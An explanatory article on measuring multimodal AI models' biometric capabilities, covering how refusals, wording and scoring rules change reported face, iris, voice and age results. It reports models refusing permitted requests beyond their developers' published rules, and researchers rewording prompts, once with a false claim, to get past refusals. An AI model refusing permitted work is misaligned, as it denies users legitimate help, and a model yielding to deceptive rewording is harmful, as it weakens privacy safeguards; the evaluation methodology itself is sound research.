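# Biometric capability evaluations of AI models: how the wording of a request and default refusals change the measured result

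## Biometric tasks, refusals and what a score can mean

Biometrics is the measurement of bodily traits, such as the face, iris or voice, to recognise people or estimate facts about them. Specialised software has done this for decades. General-purpose AI models, which accept pictures and sound as well as text, can now do some of it on request, but developers have trained many of them to refuse. A biometric capability evaluation tests how well a model performs these tasks. Its score depends on both the model's skill and how often it answers, and rewording a request can change how often the model answers without changing its skill.

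GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, is an early example. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document released with the model, lists requests that the model refuses, including one from a user who uploads two images and asks whether they show the same person. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 such pairs and the model declines all of them. She could record zero ability because the model got no pair right, no data because she has learnt nothing about how well it compares faces, or a successful safeguard because OpenAI wanted the model to decline. Each entry is defensible, but a reader who sees only "0%" in a results table cannot tell which one the evaluator meant.

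OpenAI reported in the card that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and that its accuracy on them was 0%. The card also describes its accuracy tests as a choice among five options. If the identification test took that form, a model guessing at random would have scored about 20%, so the 0% almost certainly results from refusals.

### Verification, identification and soft biometrics

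Verification means deciding whether two samples come from the same person, a one-to-one comparison. Identification means saying who a person is, either by searching a gallery of known people or by using what a model learned in training. Soft biometrics are attributes, such as age or gender, that describe a person without uniquely identifying them.

| | Verification | Identification | Soft biometrics |
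|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the passport photograph and the live picture show one person? | Which politician is in this photograph? | How old is this person? |
| Iris | Do these two scans come from the same eye? | Which registered traveller has this iris? | Is this a man's eye or a woman's? |
| Voice | Is the caller the account holder whose recording the bank keeps? | Which of these known speakers is on the tape? | Roughly how old is the speaker? |

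A model can be good at verification but very bad at identification, because it can compare two faces without knowing whose they are. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on both tasks. It gave the model a reference image of a person and asked it to find that person among other pictures, and it also asked the model to name celebrities and politicians from a single photograph.

General-purpose models encode information that is useful for biometric tasks. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) examined 41 publicly available models. They fed in images and compared faces and irises using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a picture. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of 6,000 pairs of face photographs, this method recognised 96.77% of same-person pairs at a setting that wrongly accepted 1% of different-person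 pairs. On a set of iris images, the figure was 97.55%. They also predicted gender and ethnicity from faces by adding a simple classifier. Refusals can't affect these results because the method makes no request. But the results show what the image-processing part of a model encodes, and a chatbot built on that part might still be poor at putting the comparison into words.

### Error rates

A verification system usually gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match when the score clears a threshold. It can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it judges the same; the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it judges different. Suppose a system scores 100 pairs of each kind on a scale from 0 to 100:

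| Threshold | False matches (of 100 different-person pairs) | False non-matches (of 100 same-person pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 2 |
| 60 | 8 | 8 |
| 70 | 1 | 25 |

Raising the threshold makes a system accept fewer strangers but reject more of the people it should accept. At a threshold of 60, both error rates are 8%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. It is useful for comparing systems, though few operators would choose to run a system at that threshold.

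Official requirements are far stricter on false matches. Marshalkin (2026) lists several in *Position*. The US standards institute NIST, in its digital identity guidelines, requires a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The standard for the EU's border system is a false match rate of 1 in 2,000 and a false non-match rate below 1%. The 96.77% that Sony and colleagues obtained corresponds to a false non-match rate of 3.23%, but at a false match rate of 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the NIST maximum. Their face set was also too small to show how the models perform at that maximum. It has 3,000 different-person pairs, so at 1 in 10,000 the expected number of false matches is less than one.

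A chat model that answers only "yes" or "no" has no adjustable threshold, so an evaluator gets one false match rate and one false non-match rate, which are not enough to determine an equal error rate. If the scoring script counts every refusal as "no match", a model that refuses everything will show no false matches and 100% false non-matches, the same result as a working system whose threshold is too high to accept any pair.

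### The dispute over age estimation

Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether estimating someone's age from a photograph counts as biometric processing. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the question is difficult because two articles apply different tests. Article 4(14) defines biometric data by whether they "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. Article 9 reserves its strict rules for processing meant to identify someone uniquely, which an age check is not. Whether an age check falls under Article 4(14) depends on whether the numbers the network computes between photograph and estimate are enough to tell one person from another.

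According to Marshalkin, the UK's data protection regulator decided in 2022 that a commercial age estimator did not process specially protected data. It based the decision on the purpose of the processing and left the Article 4(14) question open. In its 2024 guidance, the regulator says that protections may apply where identification is possible, even if nobody intends it. By contrast, Illinois's biometric privacy act covers scans of face geometry whatever their purpose, and the EU's AI Act lists age among the categories into which a biometric categorisation system can sort people.

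Marshalkin argues that age estimators fall outside the definition because they cannot identify anyone. The evidence is a test of 14 models on three face verification benchmarks, in which the age estimators fell about two orders of magnitude short of official thresholds. Marshalkin works for Sumsub, which develops one of the tested age estimators, as the paper discloses. Even if the result is accurate, it applies only to networks built solely to estimate age, not to a general-purpose model that also compares faces.

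### Where refusals come from

A refusal is a response that declines the task on grounds of policy, privacy or safety. Much refusal behaviour comes from training. A model gains most of its abilities in pre-training, when developers train it to predict text from a very large body of material. They then train it further on human judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and can also teach it to refuse at this stage. OpenAI describes doing this for questions that invite an unfounded conclusion about a person in a photograph, such as what personality she has. Testers produced examples, people reviewed them, and OpenAI trained the model to answer with a brief apology.

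Other refusals come from outside the trained model. A developer can place instructions on how the model should behave before the user's first message, and can run separate filters on inputs and outputs. For GPT-4V, OpenAI used a tool that read any text in an uploaded image and scored it for prohibited content. Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that users may not be able to see many of these instructions and filters. An evaluator working through a commercial product may therefore be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model, its instructions or a filter.

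Refusals can also differ between products that run on the same model. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, built an assistant on GPT-4V, and its users pleaded for descriptions of the faces around them. OpenAI wrote that it was designing a way for that product to describe faces without naming anyone. A refusal rate measured in one product may therefore be wrong for another.

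A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how someone uses it on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this because she does not follow the wording of the question. With refusals, developers can create this gap deliberately. OpenAI measured how accurately GPT-4V recognised gender, race and age, and made the model refuse most such requests because recognition could lead to harm even if it were equally accurate across groups.

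Harding and Sharadin give more general reasons to think that training on human feedback leaves most abilities in place. It changes the model's parameters little compared with the training before it, the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, and modest further training easily undoes its effect. But these reasons don't show that the model had a particular ability in the first place, so a model that refuses to compare faces may also be bad at comparing them.

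### Three quantities behind one score

A score from a biometric test can describe a model's default behaviour, its underlying ability, or the gap between them. Default behaviour is what the released product does when it receives a plain request, one that asks for the task directly and truthfully. Underlying ability is how well the model performs when refusals do not interfere. The gap is how much elicitation it takes to get from the default to the ability, where elicitation is the evaluator's work to obtain the model's best performance.

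Two models may have the same default behaviour and the same ability but differ greatly in how much effort it takes to get from one to the other. Suppose both refuse every plain request to compare faces, and both judge 95% of pairs correctly once they answer. One starts answering as soon as the evaluator rewords or reformats the request to obtain an answer. The other answers only after someone retrains it on thousands of examples. A report that gave only the refusal rate and the 95% would make the models look identical, although the first model's refusals offer much weaker protection. Harding and Sharadin suggest one way to measure the effort, which is the computing power that retraining needs before the ability appears.

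What a score measures depends on the evaluator's assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a benchmark result as evidence of capability is an inference that presupposes some theory of what being capable at a task means. They show that reported performance can depend strongly on such assumptions, and they propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers would write them down. The evaluator with 1,000 declined pairs has firm evidence about default behaviour, but to draw conclusions about ability she needs further evidence and a view on what ability is.

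### Is a withheld ability a capability?

If a system never compares faces for anyone, one might doubt that it has any real underlying ability to do so. Philosophers have long debated the same puzzle about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is far from any court, with no racquet or ball. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to serve here and now. A long-standing theory, the conditional analysis, holds that a person has an ability to do something if she would do it if she tried. In that simple form, the theory fits specific abilities best, since the player without a racquet would not serve even if she tried.

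Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to machine learning models. They count an output as an attempt when the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task, without assuming that a model tries in the way a person does. On their definition, a model has an ability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions, such as a way of phrasing the prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites this definition as its philosophical account of capability.

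To tell whether a model is attempting a task, Harding and Sharadin propose altering the input and watching the output. The answer should change when, and only when, the alteration matters to the task. Applied to face verification, the test would replace one of two matching photographs with a stranger's, which should change the answer from "same person" to "different people". Rewording the question should make no difference. A model that says "different people" to everything fails the test, even though it is right about every different-person pair. A refusal also fails, because it stays the same whichever faces are in the pictures. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail and judges the ability on the rest, with less confidence the fewer remain.

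Taken literally, the test would discard a correct answer if the model refused the same question in different words. Harding and Sharadin give rewording as an example of a change that ought not to matter, but it may cause a model with trained refusals to refuse a question it would otherwise answer. An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing answers only with other answers and counting refusals separately, which fits Harding and Sharadin's advice to report how often a model tries.

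Harding and Sharadin's account counts a withheld ability as a capability. If a perfect filter blocked every face comparison a model produced, they say, the model would keep its generic ability, which the filter only masks, but would lack a deployment-specific one. For a typical commercial chatbot, the deployment-specific ability covers what the model can do when users can change only the prompt. A product could therefore refuse every plain request and still have this ability, if some wording available to ordinary users gets an answer. They treat training on human feedback similarly, saying that it makes the model attempt tasks less often but, for most tasks, doesn't change how often its attempts succeed.

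Harding and Sharadin themselves raise the strongest objection, which concerns a model whose training worked so perfectly that it never attempted the task under any prompt. Such training seems to have removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The problem goes back to Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer in the 1960s. Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would get one if he tried to take it, but he cannot bring himself to try, and most people would say that he cannot take one.

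Harding and Sharadin reply that the definition can be amended, drawing on work by Mandelkern and colleagues on human abilities. The amendment requires that some action be practically available to the agent which would bring about the result if tried. For a text model, they suggest, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfect refuser gives such text no probability, so it lacks the ability, which is the verdict most people want. A considerable drawback is that the amendment makes ability depend on how likely a model is to answer, which was supposed to be a separate matter from how well it answers. There is then no obvious threshold for deciding whether a model that answers once in a million times has the ability. Speaking of dispositions instead of conditionals, as the talk of masking does, does not fully avoid the difficulties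 either, since Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that dispositional theories share some of the older conditional theory's problems.

The damage to current practice is limited, because Harding and Sharadin call the perfect refuser hypothetical, and a model with a 98% refusal rate does not refuse every request. A more ordinary version of the problem comes up whenever an evaluator retrains a model to get past its refusals, because the retraining might have taught the model the skill being measured. Harding and Sharadin count the retrained model as a new model, whose success is indirect evidence about the old one if the retraining took very little computing power. Marshalkin treats the age estimators similarly. In a further experiment, he attached a small network to their internal features and trained it on pictures labelled by identity, and the paper describes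 the result as a new face recognition system. There is no agreed boundary between a light adjustment and a new system, so a claim that a model is withholding an ability is hard to judge unless the evaluator also reports how much retraining it took to reveal it.

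## How often models refuse a plain request

Default behaviour is the simplest of the three quantities to measure, because the evaluator only has to make plain requests and count how often the model declines. She doesn't need a theory of what the model is capable of. But the count can change a great deal depending on whether she tests an app or a programming interface, how many times she asks, and other such choices, so she has to settle them before she starts.

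### Setting up the measurement

A plain request for face verification consists of two photographs and the question of whether they show the same person. It doesn't claim that the people pictured gave permission, state the user's profession or add a story. Even paraphrases that keep the same meaning can produce different refusal rates, so evaluators should choose the wording in advance and keep to it.

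An evaluator should send the same items to the released product, usually an app or website, and to the programming interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model. The responses can differ because the product may add instructions and filters. OpenAI ran the benchmarks of challenging prompts for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without system-level safeguards, so those scores describe the trained model and not the whole of ChatGPT.

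In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked models to alter the apparent race and sexual orientation of people in pictures. The OpenAI image model they tested eventually complied with about three-quarters of the requests. But when they checked the web versions of GPT and Google's Gemini in March 2026, Gemini complied and GPT did not. The GPT website may have been running a different model from the one they tested, but outsiders can't easily check this.

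The date of a test matters because developers update models under the same name. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. It also advises against comparing scores across cards, since policies, graders and datasets change. An evaluator therefore needs to record the exact model identifier and the test dates. Datta and colleagues give both. They ran their main experiments between 15 December 2025 and 5 January 2026, then informally repeated some requests as late as August 2026 and saw similar refusal patterns.

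An evaluator should send each item several times and record every outcome. A model can refuse a request and then grant the same request a minute later, so a single try can't distinguish an item the model always refuses from one it refuses half the time.

An evaluator should report refusals separately by task and by kind of person, because a model might refuse to name anyone but estimate ages freely, or name politicians but not private citizens. Private citizens should have consented to the use of their pictures. Artificial faces avoid the need for consent, and their lack of a true age doesn't matter for counting refusals. However, they can't be used to test identification, because there is nobody to name.

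The measured refusal rate depends on what the evaluator counts as a refusal. The grading instructions in *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of privacy risks that includes re-identifying people, count only clear refusals and treat any other output as an answer, even if it is irrelevant. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that describe images, also counts blank responses as refusals. A model that often returned blank responses would therefore have a higher refusal rate under *VISTA*'s rule than under *MultiPriv*'s.

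### OpenAI's figures for faces and voices

According to OpenAI's September 2023 account of GPT-4V, the model's refusals covered requests to name people, compare faces, identify sensitive traits such as age and race, and make "ungrounded inferences", such as which of two people is more dangerous.

To test identification, OpenAI used photos of public figures from CelebA and Celebrity Faces in the Wild, two public collections of celebrity photos, and from a set of pictures of members of Congress. For private and semi-private individuals, it used photos of employees. It reported one combined result for both groups, the refusal rate above 98% and accuracy of 0% already mentioned. Readers can't tell whether the few requests the model did not refuse concerned public figures or employees, although the privacy risk differs considerably between them.

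The 0% reflects a policy of refusing. If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses more than 98% of requests must score below 2%, however well it recognises faces. OpenAI wrote that it could "steer" accuracy to 0%, which suggests that 0% was a design target. The same card has a chart of how well the model could tell people's identities apart, which OpenAI could presumably draw only from a version or setting in which the model answered. In July 2023, Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* had reported that the system could recognise faces and that OpenAI was holding the feature back, partly because some jurisdictions require consent for the use of biometric data.

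OpenAI has since used the opposite scoring rule in some capability tests, counting refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes the company's explanation that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Counting refusals as successes would raise GPT-4V's score on the identification test from 0% to more than 98%, but neither score would measure how well it recognizes faces.

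A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing requests it should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) accounts for this by testing both kinds of request in its speaker identification evaluation. The model should refuse to name a celebrity reading a random sentence, because only the voice could identify the speaker. It should comply when the words are enough to answer the question, such as when someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address and the user asks whose line it is.

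| Speaker identification, share handled correctly | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model should refuse | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Items the model should answer | 0.70 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's scores rose on both rows, so the further training made it better at telling the two kinds of request apart, not simply more reluctant to answer. A model that refused everything would score 1.00 on the first row and zero on the second. After the training, GPT-4o still mishandled about one in six of the requests it should have answered. Neither score measures voice recognition, since the model can answer the permitted items from a transcript.

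OpenAI used one score for questions about traits inferred from a voice. It combined questions the model was supposed to refuse, about a speaker's intelligence, race or gender identity, with questions about accent, which it was supposed to answer with a hedge. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but a reader can't tell whether the remaining 16% were refusals to discuss accents or guesses about intelligence, which need opposite corrections.

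By 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had reached the maximum score on plain requests. The system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) gives both models, and the older o1, a score of 1 on plain requests to identify a person from an image. On adversarial requests, which try to get round the refusal, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77, so their refusals were not equally robust despite the identical scores on plain requests. The results don't separate public figures from private people. They also don't include the number of photographs, so a score of 1 could be based on dozens of items or thousands.

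### Refusals on neighbouring tasks

Training a model to refuse questions about identity can affect tasks that don't involve identifying anyone, such as face anti-spoofing. A bank that unlocks accounts by face has to check whether a live person is in front of the camera, or a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. This check protects people from impersonation, and it is not among the kinds of request that OpenAI listed for refusal.

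In *SHIELD*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V and Gemini through their APIs. In one set of worked examples, they showed each model a reference picture and a second picture of the same type, and asked in six ways whether the second face was real. Some versions also asked for a description of the image. GPT-4V refused three of the six versions when both pictures showed a real face, and four when the real faces wore glasses. Across the six examples of this kind, GPT-4V refused 18 of 36 questions and Gemini refused none.

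| 36 questions with a reference picture | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Gemini is ahead by 50% to 28% if refusals count as failures, but GPT-4V is ahead if they are left out, with 10 of 18 correct, or 56%. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, and there are far too few to rank the two models, but they show that the way refusals are counted can reverse a comparison. Shi and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4V refused more readily when the input contained more facial information, for example when they combined an ordinary photograph with infrared and depth images. If that holds generally, evaluators who give the model better evidence may get fewer answers.

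### Rules and behaviour in 2026

What a model refuses can differ from what its developer's usage policies forbid. OpenAI forbids facial recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them, real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by profiling them without authorisation. Its models have also refused to say who is in a single old photograph of a president, a request that involves neither a database nor live surveillance.

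The EU AI Act sets further limits. OpenAI's customer help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, lists the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases as a prohibited practice. It also lists sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The second item does not include age, so an age estimate can fall outside that prohibition even if a model has been trained to refuse it.

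OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. Plain requests don't circumvent safeguards, but a systematic count of refusals might well qualify as unsolicited safety testing. An outside evaluator would be wise to get permission first, particularly if she plans to try reworded requests later.

OpenAI's recent system cards are less useful than the older ones for finding refusal rates. The o3 card had a section on identifying people. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has headings for disallowed content, vision, accidental destruction of data and user confirmations, but none for person identification. The vision section of the Astra card, published in September, describes a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images, in which OpenAI scores responses by whether they are safe. A harmless answer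 and a refusal can both pass, so the safe-completion rate doesn't measure how often the model refuses. Finding out how often Astra declines to compare two faces would require a separate test.

In July 2025, six models received the same campaign photograph of Barack Obama through their APIs, with an instruction to name every notable person in it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL named him. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 apologised and declined. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 described a person speaking in what looked like a library or bookshop but didn't name him. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT and Claude also withheld the name, and Gemini gave it.

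Anthropic's usage policy at the time prohibited users from compromising anyone's privacy or identity, and OpenAI had a similar rule. Naming a former president in a campaign photograph seems unlikely to break either rule. The models refused more than the published rules prohibited, so an evaluator can't infer default behaviour from a policy document.

When shown a photograph of a man who is not widely known, Gemini, Llama and Qwen replied that they saw nobody notable, which was a fair answer to the question. Mistral's model replied that it could not identify people in images, although it had just named Obama. A script that searches for such phrases would record a privacy refusal, but the model may not have known the man. Evaluators need a separate category for admissions of ignorance, because these are often the right answer for private people.

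The comparison used only a handful of pictures, so it can show that the developers differed but not by how much. It also tested mid-2025 models, and their successors may behave differently. Gemini readily named public figures, but it did not answer every question about a face. Datta and colleagues later used 150 artificial faces to ask Gemini and GPT models whether the person shown was gay or straight, and both consistently refused. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%.

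### The same request, five times

The main experiment by Datta and colleagues shows in detail how unstable refusals can be, because the researchers repeated identical requests, which few studies of refusal do. The models had to redraw a face so that the person looked, for instance, Hispanic and gay. They did not have to compare faces or identify anyone, so the percentages can't stand in for refusal rates on verification, identification or age estimation.

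The study used 1,002 artificial faces, 334 from each of three collections. Each face came with eight requests in everyday English, which combined one of four racial or ethnic identities with one of two sexual orientations. OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image received each request five times under identical conditions. A smaller check used 100 photographs of real people.

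| Requests still refused after five tries | OpenAI model | Google model |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Face (artificial) | 29.94% | 0.074% |
| MSFake (artificial) | 16.58% | 0% |
| HyperFace (artificial) | 24.44% | 0.112% |
| FairFace (real people) | 21.25% | 2.75% |

Across all the artificial faces, 1,896 of 8,016 requests to the OpenAI model (23.7%) failed on all five tries, as did five requests to the Google model. A request counts as refused only if all five tries failed, so the OpenAI model's refusal rate on a single try was at least 23.7%. That rate would have been about 85% if the model had granted every other request just once in five tries, and the published figure is consistent with any rate in between. A user who asks once could therefore be refused much more often than one who is prepared to ask five times.

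If every request had the same chance *p* of refusal on each try, independently of the other tries, the chance of five refusals in a row would be *p*⁵. A model that refused three-quarters of the time would then refuse all five tries for about 23.7% of requests (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.237), which matches the observed result. The real pattern is certainly less regular, since some requests drew more refusals than others, but readers can't recover the refusal rate for a single try when an evaluator reports only the outcome after several.

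Datta and colleagues found that the OpenAI model often refused a request on one try and granted it on another. The Google model was more consistent, but it rarely refused, so it was mostly consistent in complying. An open-weight Qwen model, which anyone can download and run, refused nothing.

Refusal rates also depended on which faces were used. With the same eight requests, the OpenAI model refused nearly twice as often on one artificial collection as on another. For the Google model, the larger difference was between real and artificial faces. It refused only 2.75% of the time on real faces, but that was more than forty times its rate on artificial ones. An evaluator who used only artificial faces for ethical reasons could wrongly conclude that a model never refuses requests about the photographs users upload.

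### Uneven refusal across groups

Refusal rates also varied with the identity named in the request. The OpenAI model refused to make people look gay more often than to make them look straight, and Datta and colleagues report more refusals for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black and White ones. They also requested faces of people with or without a criminal record. Under their first wording, the OpenAI model refused 79.3% of requests for a Black person with a criminal record and 17.3% of requests for one without. They later revised the wording to keep mugshot backgrounds and police placards out of the pictures, and with the final wordings both companies' models complied more than 97% of the time.

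In that study the request itself named the group, so the model could have been reacting to the words. *VISTA* reports refusals by the group of the person in the image, for questions about people's appearance and character. Four of its six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, and unevenly:

| Refusal rate by group shown | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
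|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8% | 35.4% | 41.4% | 37.5% | 36.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% | 49.1% | 58.3% |

Both models refused most often for Asian faces, about 15 percentage points more often than for the group with the fewest refusals. The gap appeared in blank responses, general disclaimers about judging by appearance and outright refusals, so it does not depend on how broadly one defines a refusal. Whether the gap would appear for face verification is unknown.

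If refusals count as wrong answers, a difference in refusal rates between groups could easily look like a difference in skill. Suppose Qwen2-VL compared faces with 90% accuracy in every group whenever it answered, but refused at the rates in the table. It would score 44% on Asian faces and 58% on Black faces, a gap of 14 points that comes entirely from refusals. Leaving the refusals out would remove the gap in this hypothetical case. In practice, the unanswered pictures might be the harder ones, and then accuracy on the rest would overstate the model's skill most for the group it refused most often.

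## What happened to scores when researchers reworded the request

Because refusals are little evidence of ability, several research groups from 2024 onwards reworded the request until the model answered, then scored the answers. Four studies did this with faces or irises. A fifth compared three wordings on the same pairs of faces, using a model that answered all three. The scores are often high, but none of the first four studies recorded how often the plain request failed, so they provide limited evidence about the effect of wording.

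### GPT-4 on three sets of faces

Hassanpour, Kowsari and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT and Biometrics*, tested GPT-4 on face verification, gender and age. The model refused a plain request to compare two faces but answered a reworded one that included a false statement about the pictures. For verification, the researchers used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and two harder datasets: AgeDB, where photographs of the same person can be many years apart, and CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles.

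*How Good is ChatGPT at Face Biometrics?* (DeAndres-Tame, Tolosana and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 random pairs from each of seven sets, including those three. GPT-4 again refused a plain request and answered a reworded one, but for the scored test the researchers chose wording that made no false claim about the pictures.

| GPT-4's verification accuracy | LFW | AgeDB | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|
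| Hassanpour and colleagues | 95.15% | 78.63% | 88.69% |
| DeAndres-Tame and colleagues | 93.50% | 77.30% | 86.40% |

The two rows differ by 1.3 to 2.3 points. A sample of 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points at these accuracies, so chance alone could produce gaps of about this size. The two wordings therefore gave similar accuracy when the model answered. This fits Harding and Sharadin's view that training on human feedback mostly changes how often a model attempts a task rather than how often its attempts succeed.

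It is weak support, though, because the studies differed in many other ways. On LFW, the specialised face matcher that Hassanpour and colleagues ran for comparison scored 99.57%, while the two that DeAndres-Tame and colleagues ran scored 96.40% and 96.80%. The pairs, or the way the researchers prepared the images, were probably not equivalent. Hassanpour and colleagues also don't state how many pairs they sent to GPT-4.

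The studies also differed in how they scored answers. Hassanpour and colleagues had GPT-4 classify each of its own replies as positive, negative or neutral, but they don't explain how they counted the neutral ones. In one LFW example they present as a correct match, GPT-4 wrote that the pictures could show the same person but that it could not reach a definitive conclusion. A human grader might have recorded that as no answer, and the researchers acknowledge that human grading could change their figures.

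DeAndres-Tame and colleagues obtained a yes or no answer with a confidence figure from GPT-4, and used these to compute equal error rates of 8.60% on LFW, 13.40% on CFP-FP and 22.40% on AgeDB. At first GPT-4 reported 100% confidence every time, even when it was wrong, and the figures varied only after the researchers revised the request. An equal error rate based on a model's stated confidence therefore depends partly on how well the evaluator words the request.

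Both groups found that GPT-4 identified gender well and age less well. Hassanpour and colleagues report that it classified gender correctly in all 5,400 photographs in a balanced set, against 99% for DeepFace, a specialised program. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues measured 94.05% accuracy on a different set of 1,000 images. For age, Hassanpour and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true age fell within the range GPT-4 gave, which it did for 299 of 400 photographs. A wider range is more likely to include the true age, and GPT-4's ranges for people over 60 often spanned decades.

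The same researchers also tried 100 artificial faces and report no errors in estimating their ages. An artificial face has no true age, so it is unclear what would count as an error. In the one example they print, DeepFace estimated 37 and GPT-4 estimated late 20s to mid-30s.

A smaller test gave similar results for ordinary face matching. Robin Kramer, a psychologist at the University of Lincoln, described it in an article republished by the news site Stuff. ChatGPT judged 37 of 40 pairs correctly (92.5%) on the Glasgow face matching test, where people average 81.3%. Kramer called these initial explorations, not a peer-reviewed study. A later peer-reviewed paper, *Fusing ChatGPT and human decisions in unfamiliar face matching* (Kramer, 2025), found that combining one person's decisions with ChatGPT's was more accurate than individuals alone or simulated pairs of people. ChatGPT's answers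 must therefore have added some information that a second person's would not.

### Twelve comparisons in one image

DeAndres-Tame and colleagues also varied the number of face pairs in each image, a change unrelated to persuading the model to answer. They ran every comparison twice, once with a single pair and once with twelve pairs in a numbered grid, because OpenAI's interface limited them to 100 requests a day at first and 500 later, and each request cost money.

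| Set of faces | One pair per image | Twelve pairs per image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW (good quality) | 93.50% | 74.60% | 18.90 |
| CFP-FP (frontal and profile) | 86.40% | 70.20% | 16.20 |
| QUIS-CAMPI (surveillance) | 79.20% | 69.80% | 9.40 |
| AgeDB (different ages) | 77.30% | 62.70% | 14.60 |
| BUPT (balanced by ethnicity and gender) | 76.92% | 65.27% | 11.65 |
| ROF (sunglasses and masks) | 75.95% | 59.96% | 15.99 |
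| TinyFaces (very low resolution) | 72.47% | 61.10% | 11.37 |
| Average | 80.19% | 66.23% | 13.96 |

With the grid, GPT-4's average equal error rate rose from 21.19% to 34.96%. If half the pairs showed the same person, guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the grid removed nearly half of GPT-4's advantage over guessing. An evaluator who used the grid to save money would have reported much worse performance.

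The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because GPT-4 had to find the faces in the grid before it could compare them. But the text of the request also changed to explain the numbered cells, and each pair took up only a small part of the image. The experiment can't separate these causes. Refusals could also have contributed, because one refused grid would lose twelve answers at once. The researchers don't report the number of refusals for either layout.

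How the pictures are prepared can matter even when there is no request. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, compared embeddings from LFW images cropped in three ways. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the open model OpenCLIP recognised 64.97% of same-person pairs with the tightest crop and 81.73% with the loosest, which left in hair, ears and shoulders. The rate for ArcFace, a specialised matcher, fell from 98.86% to 32.88%, presumably because its developers trained it on tight crops. Comparing the two models on only one kind of crop could greatly exaggerate or understate the gap between them.

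The number of pictures per person is another setting that can affect the score. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an equal error rate of 10.43% on one benchmark and 34.98% on another. The benchmark with the lower error rate supplies several pictures of each person, so the researchers could average the model's scores over many comparisons. Part of the difference may also come from harder faces in the other benchmark. An evaluator who changes both the wording of a request and one of these settings won't know which change affected the score.

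### Pairs chosen because they were hard

In *ChatGPT Meets Iris Biometrics*, Farmanifard and Ross (2024) found that GPT-4 refused a plain request to compare two iris images but answered a reworded one. They then compared the model with VeriEye, a commercial iris matcher, on pairs that were difficult for VeriEye. From each of three datasets, they took the ten same-eye pairs with VeriEye's lowest similarity scores and the ten different-eye pairs with its highest.

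They report an accuracy of about 70% on 80 pairs. Their pair-by-pair list has only 60, of which GPT-4 judged 35 correctly, or 58%. The list is more informative than either total:

| GPT-4's correct judgements | Same-eye pairs | Different-eye pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-Iris-Interval | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ND-Iris-0405 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| IIT-Delhi | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

GPT-4 labeled 17 of the 20 CASIA pairs a match, so its perfect score on the same-eye pairs is due in large part to a bias toward that answer. It labeled most of the ND pairs non-matches. The 30 same-eye pairs also come from only nine eyes, and seven of the ten ND pairs show one person's left eye, so a single unusual eye could shift the result considerably.

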